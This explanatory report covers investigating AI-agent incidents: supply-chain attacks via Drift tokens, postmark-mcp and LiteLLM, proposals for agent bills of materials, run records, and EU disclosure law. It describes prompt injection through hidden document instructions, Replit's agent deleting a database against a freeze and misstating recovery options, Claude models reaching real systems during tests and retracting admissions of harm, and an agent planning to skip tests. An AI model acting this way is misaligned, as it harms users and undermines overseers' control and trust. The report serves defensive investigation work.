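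### Drift: a chatbot's access to customer records

Salesloft, a sales-software company, owned Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without a password.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft said the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). CyberScoop noted that Salesloft still hadn't explained how they got into the account. The tokens gave the attackers direct access to the data, so they didn't need to trick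 Drift's model.

One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline.

| Date in 2025 | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 August | Attackers log in to its Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
| 17 August | They copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens and posts a public notice |
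| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and widens its investigation |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies affected customers |

Cloudflare needed to know whether it used Drift, what Drift's credentials gave access to, and what the data contained. An SBOM for Cloudflare's own software would not normally cover a chatbot that another company hosts. A broader inventory that included outside services could have shown whether Cloudflare used Drift, but that was the easiest of the three things to find out.

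Many customers had trouble answering the second question because the official answer changed. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) first repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, on 28 August, they told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Attackers had also used Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Customers could find their connections on Drift's settings page. A company with its own list of Drift's tokens could have revoked them all on the first day, without relying on the vendor's assessment.

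The third question was the hardest to answer. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so. Its engineers wrote their own search tools and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, credentials that let programs control a customer's account. They replaced all the tokens and found no sign of misuse. A permission list would have labeled this data "support cases", so a responder relying on it would have underestimated the danger. The graph has to include secrets left in the data, and finding them requires searching the data.

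Cloudflare learned of the breach 11 days after the attackers got in and 6 days after the theft. An earlier warning from Salesloft might have shortened that delay, but better records of Cloudflare's own permissions wouldn't have, because Cloudflare had no reason to look. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days before Cloudflare heard from anyone, though the attackers already had the data by then. Better records could have helped only in the ten days between Cloudflare learning of the breach and notifying its customers, and Cloudflare spent much of that time searching the stolen text.

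### postmark-mcp: the same permission, used differently

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the publisher had copied code from Postmark's official project. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't previously published its MCP server on npm.

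Victims needed to know whether anyone in the company had installed version 1.0.16 or later, and what the emails since then had contained. They could have checked the first in an SBOM that listed the package and version. But Koi warns that developers install MCP servers on their own, so they don't appear in their companies' inventories. A company might have had complete SBOMs for all its products and still missed a copy on an engineer's laptop.

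At first, scanning even a complete inventory would not have flagged the malicious package. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September, and OSV, a public vulnerability database, published its entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September. For those nine days, a scanner using OSV had nothing to match. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) lists no CVE number for the case, so a scanner relying on CVE numbers could have missed it for longer.

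A permission list wouldn't have revealed the attack either, because the server could already send email to any address before version 1.0.16. Having an employee approve each message wouldn't have helped, because the server added the blind copy after the agent made its request. The employee would have approved a normal message to a normal recipient. Once the attack was known, the permission list would have been useful for showing which agents had used the tool and what data they could have put in an email.

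The number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, but Koi gave no evidence for that share. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and gives 15 September as the date the publisher uploaded the package. If that date is right, the package had only two days to build a reputation through its 15 harmless versions before the attack, even though Koi describes it as a trusted part of developers' daily work.

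The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new downloads but left installed copies running, so each company still had to find and remove its own copies. The stolen emails could also contain passwords, which, as with Drift, could give the attacker access to other systems. Postmark advised users to consider replacing any passwords sent by email.

### LiteLLM: every credential on the machine

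LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, people download it over 95 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which searched for credentials and sent them to the attackers' server. These included credentials for cloud accounts and databases, and the keys that engineers use to log in to other machines.

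PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, traces the attack in its *Incident Report* (2026) to an exposed credential and a compromised dependency, the SBOM tool Trivy. LiteLLM had been using Trivy to scan for security problems during its release process, according to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU that repeats the maintainers' statement. An SBOM of the library that users received wouldn't normally list such a tool, so they couldn't have learned from it that a problem in Trivy put them at risk.

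LiteLLM's maintainers say that version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and that it and version 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, put the window at a few hours. Because these estimates differ, a cautious responder would check every installation from that day.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the malicious code quickly but largely by luck. He investigated because he noticed his laptop "stuttering hard" (InfoQ, 2026). If the code had used less computing power, it might have stayed available for much longer.

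Early reports were also incomplete. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) initially named only version 1.82.8 and added 1.82.7 at 12:30 UTC, so a team that searched its inventories at noon would have had to search again. At 13:03, FutureSearch reported that the project owner's account had closed the public discussion of the attack and that hundreds of bots were flooding it with messages. It concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts, so for a while users couldn't trust information that seemed to come from the supplier.

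Victims first had to find out which machines had installed either version. Saved SBOMs and lock files could show this for software that a company had built that day. According to METU's notice, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. The maintainers later helped with the search by publishing scanning scripts and the hashes of versions they had checked, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

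Next, victims had to find out which credentials had been on each machine, and no SBOM lists those. The agent's permission list would have been misleading, because the malicious code didn't use the agent's tools. Willison explains that installing version 1.82.8 of the package was enough to trigger the code. A test agent with no tools could have exposed a company's main cloud account if an engineer had installed it on a laptop that held the account's key. For a compromised library, a permission graph therefore has to include the machine and all the credentials on it, as well as those the company meant the agent to use.

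The retailer would be in a similar position if its orchestration library depended on LiteLLM. The attacker could take the order and email credentials from the machine that runs the agent. Requiring approval for refunds would help only if the order server enforced it.

### Four proposals for recording the links

Researchers published at least four designs in 2026 that record some of this information. The designs differ mainly in where the information comes from and how much they have been tested.

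Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM covers more of the permission graph than the other formats. It has fields for each tool's permissions and side effects, the scope of credentials, the sensitivity of data, and approval rules. People have to declare these facts, though they can mark a field "unknown". Dutta and Moharir wrote files for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and made 33 deliberate changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program detected all 33 changes and identified the type of each.

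Comparing two structured files is easy, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The test showed that the program detects declared changes. If an administrator gives the email server access to the mailbox and nobody updates the file, the program will find no difference. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their design depends on accurate declarations.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids much of this problem by reading an agent's source code. The tool works on Python programs that use any of five common agent frameworks. It produces a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, with separate links for how the parts fit together, which parts can call others, and where information can flow.

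In AgentFlow's worked example, a research agent can search the web and hand tasks to a second agent, which can send email through an MCP server. The code requires approval for every email. A plain list of components would show two agents and two tools. AgentFlow's graph also shows that the research agent can reach the email tool through the second agent, and that this path includes an approval step.

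The researchers collected 5,399 real projects and compared AgentFlow with three existing inventory tools on 100 of them. AgentFlow analysed 98 and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 components but no links, and Cisco's found 141 components and 22 links. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the inventories, so these counts show only how much each tool reported.

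The paper does test AgentFlow's accuracy on a related task, finding agents in which text from a prompt can influence a powerful tool. AgentFlow flagged 238 projects, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand. They confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, such as one that could only read a database. They also checked 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found that it should have flagged 9 of them. Those misses are more worrying than the false alarms for a responder who mostly wants to rule agents out.

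AgentFlow's graph doesn't include credentials. It could show that the retailer's agent can call the email server, but not whether the server's credential gives access to the mailbox, because an administrator sets that in the email system, not in the code. AgentFlow also doesn't cover ready-made agents such as Claude Code, or agents that people build without writing code.

The third design is for skills, which are packages that teach an agent a task, usually with written instructions and sometimes with scripts. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that checks whether a skill could do more than it declares. It grades access to each kind of resource as none, read, write or admin. It then produces a skill bill of materials in CycloneDX format, which lists the skill's declared capabilities, dependencies and trust score.

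Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and the reported scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. The test didn't measure whether the inventory helps anyone respond to an incident. A declaration alone also doesn't restrict a skill. Bhardwaj notes that skills for the agent OpenClaw run with all of the agent's privileges on the computer, so a responder has to assume that a malicious skill could use any of them.

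The Agent Bill of Materials from Chu is the least developed of the four. It combines the model, prompt, tools and software packages in one document. A sample entry for an MCP server that manages files lists the server's version, hash, last security review date, and permission to read one folder and write to another. The entry has no fields for approval steps or for the credential a tool uses. Chu provides a formal schema, a program that checks whether a file follows it, and 12 small tests of that program, but no tool to generate the inventory and no trial on real agents.

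Koi detected the attack on Postmark's users by noticing a change in the package's behaviour, so Chu goes too far in arguing that attacks like it are "structurally undetectable" without such an inventory. An Agent Bill of Materials would have recorded a new version and hash for 1.0.16, as it would for any harmless update.

| Proposal | Where the facts come from | Tested on | Main gap for a responder |
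|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRiskBOM | People declare them | 13 agents, with 33 deliberate changes | Declarations may be wrong or out of date |
| AgentFlow | A program reads the source code | 5,399 projects; inventories compared on 100 | Credentials and what they open |
| Skill bill of materials | A program analyses each skill | 540 skills, for detecting malicious ones | Declared limits may not be enforced |
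| Agent Bill of Materials | No generator yet | No agents | Credentials and approval steps |

None of these tests measured whether responders found or contained a problem sooner. The first two designs would work well together. A company could use AgentFlow to find each agent's tools and approval steps, then fill in the credentials from the settings of its email, order and customer systems. Those settings control what a credential can do, so they are better evidence than anyone's declaration of what it can do. The company could store the result in AgentRiskBOM's format and compare it with a newly generated record every night.

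### Tools that arrive while the agent runs

Even a nightly copy of the tool list can be out of date by morning. Wang, Hou and colleagues note that agents can discover, install and use third-party tools while they run. Suppose a shopper sends a retailer's agent a photo of a broken kettle in a format the agent can't open. If the retailer allows it, the agent could search a public marketplace, install a skill that converts photos, and finish the conversation. The previous night's list would not include that skill.

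Something similar seems to have happened in the LiteLLM attack. According to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a second-hand account, the malicious version reached McMahon's laptop when an MCP plugin in his code editor reconnected and downloaded LiteLLM with 77 transitive dependencies, without anyone choosing to install it that morning.

Agents can pick up malicious tools from public marketplaces. Bhardwaj reports that in early 2026, Koi identified 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on OpenClaw's marketplace, or about 12%. A scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed 157 malicious ones, less than 0.2%. The first count came during an attack on one marketplace, so the second rate is probably closer to the usual risk, though scans miss some malicious skills.

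Skills are also harder to list than ordinary packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) explains that they have no standard way to declare their dependencies. A skill might name a required package in its metadata, mention another skill in its plain-English instructions, and download something else from a script. An inventory tool has to check all three places.

Checking each skill separately isn't enough either. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) deals with skills that pass a security scan individually but are unsafe together. For instance, an agent with one skill that reads customer records and another that posts text to a website could publish the records.

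A company can restrict which tools an agent may add. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that agents use an MCP server only if it presents a signed document. The document states the server's publisher, version and capabilities, and can limit the server to certain internet addresses. Because the signature covers the version, approval of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 wouldn't have carried over to 1.0.16. Someone would have had to sign again, but might not have noticed the extra line. The limit on internet addresses probably wouldn't have helped, since the blind copies went out as ordinary email through a service the tool was supposed to use.

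The alternative is to let the agent add tools but keep a record of them. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials for each run, which lists separately the skills that were installed, those the agent could see, and those it used. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the company could search for the runs that used it and set aside those where it was only installed. The list of installed components matters more for a malicious package like LiteLLM 1.82.8, which does its damage on installation.

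A company can also prepare for tools it doesn't know about by listing the agent's credentials. Even if the photo skill is new, it can't pay refunds unless it can access the order credential or get the model to call the order server. Credentials usually change less often than tools, and an administrator has to grant most of them. So even if the retailer can't predict which tools its agent will use, it can work out the most damage they could do by checking the credentials on the machine, the data the agent can read, and the actions it can take without approval.

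## Reconstructing what an agent did

A permission graph can show that the retailer's support agent was able to email a shopper's address to a stranger. It can show the same for every other agent with that email tool, though most of them never sent the address. Two agents with identical inventories and permissions can behave differently because one opened a product manual with a hidden instruction and the other didn't. Investigators have to read the run record, the stored log of one run, to find out which agent sent the address and what happened just before.

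For the leaked address, a useful run record would include the following.

| What to record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including documents and tool results | A product manual told the agent to forward the customer's details |
| Model version and full system prompt | Whether either one changed before the leak |
| Tool calls, with their exact contents and results | The email left at 14:05, and the mail system accepted it |
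| Approvals, and what the approver saw | An employee approved a summary that left out the recipient |
| Environment: the databases, networks and credentials in use | The agent was working with live customer data |
| Identity of the agent, the run and the user | Which agent sent the email, and in whose conversation |

If the record shows only that the agent asked the email server to send a message, investigators can't tell whether the message went out. Even a full record on the retailer's side may not be enough. The malicious postmark-mcp server, for example, added blind copies that an agent's log wouldn't have shown, so investigators would have needed the mail service's log as well.

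### Matching causes to evidence

A log of events doesn't explain why they happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding the causes. It draws on aviation and other fields where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes rather than stopping at the last mistake. The framework has three classes of cause and identifies the information an investigator would need to check whether each one contributed.

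| Class of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of the leak | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | The orchestration library doesn't filter instructions out of documents | System prompt, documentation, change logs, logs from the scaffolding |
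| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | A brand's manual contained a hidden instruction | User's messages, retrieved text, tool versions, access and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out a step | The model treated the manual's text as an order from the retailer | Reasoning traces, replies and actions |

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Both the trace and the agent's actions can be evidence for any of the three classes. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for a pattern of mistakes, and don't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

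Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. With only public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's defences had failed to catch the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those faults probably need different repairs, and the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace might have shown which one Microsoft had to fix.

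The framework has been tested little, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". The framework's table of information has no entry for human approvals, which investigators need to establish who let an email or a refund go through. Its three classes also lack a level for organisational influences, which the aviation method it cites includes, so a misunderstanding between two companies has no obvious place.

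### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-startup community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from plain-English requests. The app's database then lost its contents, which SaaStr puts at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his warnings 11 times in capital letters.

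Most of what outsiders know comes from screenshots of the agent's replies. In one, which heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes, the agent wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Read literally, this apparent confession means that the database looked empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. An earlier command may have deleted the records, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place and then deleted them itself. The command's name doesn't show which happened, because "db:push" runs whatever script the project has under that label.

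| Question | What the published accounts offer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the records disappear? | The agent's statement afterwards | A database log with row counts before and after each command |
| What did the command do? | Its name | The script's text and the command's output |
| Which model was running? | Apparently Claude 4 Sonnet, after a switch from Opus 4 | The model version in every log entry |
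| Did the freeze instruction reach the model? | Lemkin's account and the agent's admission | The full text of each prompt |

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which reproduces a report from The Register. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. SaaStr believes the agent had no access to that documentation, in which case its answer was little better than a guess. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he had since learned.

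No one disputes that Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so an agent working on a draft could change real data. Lemkin hadn't known this. He could have learned it from a record of which database each session used, but not from an inventory that just listed "database" as a component. Replit now connects the agent to a separate development database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. The press accounts are based on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the systems involved under general names such as "Replit AI agent", without a model version, so researchers couldn't use it to check whether one model version deletes databases more often than another.

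In April 2026, another coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An agent with that much access could also delete its own run record, so companies should keep run records where the agent's credentials don't work.

### Tests with an open internet connection

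In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched old records of its cybersecurity tests to see whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had reached the real systems of three outside organisations. A fuller study that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident.

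In every case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew the connection was open. Anyone who relied on the prompt to understand the test would have been wrong about the most important fact of its set-up. Even an accurate inventory of the model, prompt and tools might not have revealed the connection. Anthropic later searched for traces of the connection itself, such as public internet addresses in the transcripts.

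A record of network access would also distinguish this case from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude had deliberately been given internet access in that case and then took unauthorised actions online. An investigator of the UK case would therefore ask what limits the testers had set rather than who had left the connection open.

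Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept the transcripts. It first reviewed 141,006 runs with the help of AI agents, but the agents missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, it found the fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, the evaluation group that had published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the OpenAI incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic might never have found the January incident if it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days.

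### How far to trust a model's explanation

The transcripts showed what the models did, but Anthropic changed its mind about why they did it. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then, it thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

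Much of the evidence concerns one model, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from its run, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It could apparently tell real systems from simulated ones, but not during the task.

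The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan, then ran the model from that point. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. What the model wrote about its target therefore seems to have had little effect on what it did. It abandoned its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet.

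The model also gave unreliable answers when questioned. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

These figures come from one company's study of its own model in an unusual test, with other AI models grading most of the answers. They don't show how often a model's explanation is wrong in ordinary use. Explanations can also be useful. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Anthropic still trusts traces and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.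 Investigators can reasonably use explanations as leads, then check them against the tool calls and results. In the Replit case, testing the rollback once was more informative than anything the agent wrote about it.

To rerun a model, investigators need access to the model itself as well as a transcript. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, use complete transcripts or the original environments, and interview staff. A deployer can save its own transcripts, but only the provider can keep a retired version of a hosted model available.

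### Telling one agent from another

Investigators also have to find the right run record. If forty teams at a retailer build agents that share one email credential, the email service's log will show the credential and the time but not which agent sent the message. Giving each agent its own credential would narrow the search to one agent. If the agent also attached a run number to every tool call, investigators could trace an entry in the email log to the conversation that produced it.

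Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or other component. They note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. The retailer could do the same by printing the run number at the bottom of each confirmation email.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several other proposals for giving agents identities that outside companies could check. The Agent Name Service would work like the internet's directory of domain names, and the NANDA Index would attach verifiable statements of an agent's capabilities and permissions. The paper's own prototype, also called AgentHub, is a registry that links evidence about an agent to a particular version. Publishers can add entries to its log of status changes, such as "deprecated"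 or "revoked", but can't alter old ones. A company that dealt with someone else's agent on 10 March could check whether the agent's publisher had revoked that version by then.

The first tests of AgentHub measured how well it matched requests to suitable agents, not whether it helped anyone trace an agent after an incident. A registry entry also covers every copy of an agent's version, and thousands of copies might run at once, so investigators would still need the deployer's records to find the run and the user.

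### Tying each run to its components

If a run record names the agent but not its components, investigators have to rely on the latest inventory, which may be out of date. For example, if the retailer makes an inventory on 3 March and the agent sends a shopper's address to a stranger a week later, the components may have changed in between.

| Component | Inventory of 3 March | In use on 10 March |
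|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Orchestration library | 1.6 | 1.7, since Monday 9 March |
| Description of the "send" tool | "Send an email to a customer" | "Send an email to a customer and copy it to the archive address below", since Friday 6 March |

The run record shows that the model copied the email to an address nobody recognises. The old inventory doesn't list an archive, so responders would probably suspect the model or a product manual. If they checked the current software, they would find that the library had changed the day before the leak and might blame that change. The real cause is the new tool description, which the email vendor wrote.

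The retailer could avoid this confusion by tying every run to a dated snapshot of the agent's components:

1. When the agent starts, and whenever a component changes, the software that runs it saves a file with the model version, system prompt, lock file, tool descriptions, permissions, approval settings and network access.
2. The software computes a hash of the file.
3. It writes the hash into every run record, along with the time.
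4. It stores the file where the agent can't change it.

One snapshot can cover thousands of runs if no components change. In the example, the runs between Friday and Monday share one hash, and those after the library update share another. Responders can search for both hashes to list the affected conversations without reading any of them. At 200 conversations a day, the list would contain up to 1,000. A long run may need several hashes because its components can change partway through. Anthropic's test runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

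A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the snapshot since the run, provided that nobody could edit both the snapshot and the run record. The retailer could guard against that by sending each day's hashes to an outside company. But a hash can't show that the snapshot was accurate when it was made. If the software had copied "no internet access" from the prompt in Anthropic's tests, the snapshot would have contained the same mistake. The software could better check for internet access by trying to open a public web page at the start of each run. For the hosted model and the email server, the retailer can record only what the suppliers report.

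The advisory system from Radanliev and colleagues also links an inventory to what the agent ran. In 31% of the cases involving AI components, extending the inventory to cover those components changed the system's assessment of whether a flaw was exploitable. This suggests that the extra detail can matter, but the workloads were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test whether the link helped anyone investigate an incident.

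Some commercial products already save much of this information. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include code, files, connected databases and the conversation with the agent. These snapshots are mainly for undoing mistakes. Since a rollback can also return the conversation to an earlier state, a user who suspects the agent caused a problem should copy the conversation before restoring anything.

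### What to keep, and for how long

Storage is cheap for an agent like the retailer's. If each run record takes up 200 kilobytes, 200 conversations a day produce about 15 gigabytes a year, which would cost about 30 cents a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. A company with a million conversations a day would have 73 terabytes after a year and pay about $1,460 a month. Searching the records can cost much more. If each of Anthropic's 9.2 million closer reviews had cost one cent, the total would have been $92,000.

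Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. The retailer's logs would contain addresses, complaints and any passwords that shoppers pasted into the chat. A thief could take them all at once, as happened to Cloudflare's support cases. Replacing each email address with its hash wouldn't hide it well, because a thief could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Random codes are safer if the retailer keeps the list that links them to shoppers in a separate system.

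Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period that companies can extend when an investigation begins, and keeping them longer for riskier agents, such as those that can make purchases from users' accounts.

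Short retention periods are a problem when people discover the damage late. Replit's *Data recovery* lists 7 days of history for production databases on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A Core customer who notices missing records ten days after the loss can no longer use that history to restore them or find out when they disappeared.

The retailer could compromise by keeping the less sensitive parts of each record for longer. The periods here are only illustrative.

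| What to keep | How long |
|---|---|
| Full conversations, retrieved documents and reasoning traces | 90 days |
| Times, tool names, approvals, run numbers, user codes and snapshot hashes | 2 years |
| Snapshots | As long as any run record refers to them |
| Everything related to an open incident | Until the case closes |

Under this scheme, a retailer that learned of the altered tool description after six months could still identify the affected runs and warn the shoppers, but it couldn't tell them exactly what each email had contained. It should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, to preserve the remaining records. Keeping full transcripts for years would make sense for Anthropic's security tests, because they ran on systems with no access to customer data and so there was much less privacy to protect.

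## Reporting the facts and assigning responsibility

With good run records, the retailer can work out how its support agent came to email a shopper's address to a stranger. But the shopper, the brands on the site and the email vendor's other customers still don't know what happened. Several laws specify who must tell them, but few require anyone to disclose an agent's components.

If the shopper is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes the most immediate duty. The retailer must report the leak to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, which it may not be when only one address leaks, the retailer must also tell the shopper without undue delay. If the email vendor handles the data for the retailer and discovers the leak, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. None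 of these notices has to name the faulty component, so the shopper could learn about the leak without learning whose software caused it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when the Act applies in full, manufacturers must draw up a machine-readable SBOM for each product and keep it in a technical file for at least ten years. They must show the file to regulators who give a reason for asking. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, but if they choose to share it with customers, they must tell them where to find it.

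The Act requires the SBOM to cover only top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly, while CISA's baseline also requires transitive ones. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the Act and still leave out a library like Log4j if the product uses it only through another component. However, the European Commission can specify the SBOM's contents in more detail.

The Act's reporting rules, which have applied since 11 September 2026, are more useful to responders. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident that affects its product's security, such as malicious code in an update.

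| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protection becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The European Commission's guidance page *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that manufacturers report once, through a single online platform. The report goes to a national cyber-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this in exceptional cases.

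The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. So a deadline for telling authorities wouldn't necessarily have made Cloudflare's warning about Drift arrive sooner. If a manufacturer is slow to warn its users, the response team may warn them.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it up the supply chain to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. If a company discovers a flaw in smallzip while repairing its own product, for example, it must tell smallzip's maintainers, who can then fix the flaw for everyone.

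The reporting duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers only have to report the problems they learn of, and don't have to search their old products for them.

The Act fits agents less well. It covers a remote service if a product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it, but it generally does not cover software offered only as a hosted service. The retailer's support agent and the vendor's hosted email server may therefore fall outside it, though an MCP server sold for download would probably be covered. The duty to report vulnerabilities also applies only when a malicious actor is involved, so it does not cover a model that simply misreads a request and refunds the wrong person.

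### The AI Act

The EU AI Act's main documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

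The kettle agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but the retailer might buy another agent to screen job applicants. That agent's provider would have to write the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act describes. This includes software versions, how the components fit together, and how the provider used models or tools from other companies. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess compliance, and the retailer has no general right to see it.

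The rules on suppliers would do more to get component facts to the people who need them. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will receive. Since the provider has to investigate serious incidents, a sensible agreement would include help with those investigations. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The rule exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the volunteers behind an open-source orchestration library don't have to make such an agreement, but the developer of an open-weight model does.

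A second rule applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must share its documentation and the system's known failure modes, and allow testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will probably say so in their terms.

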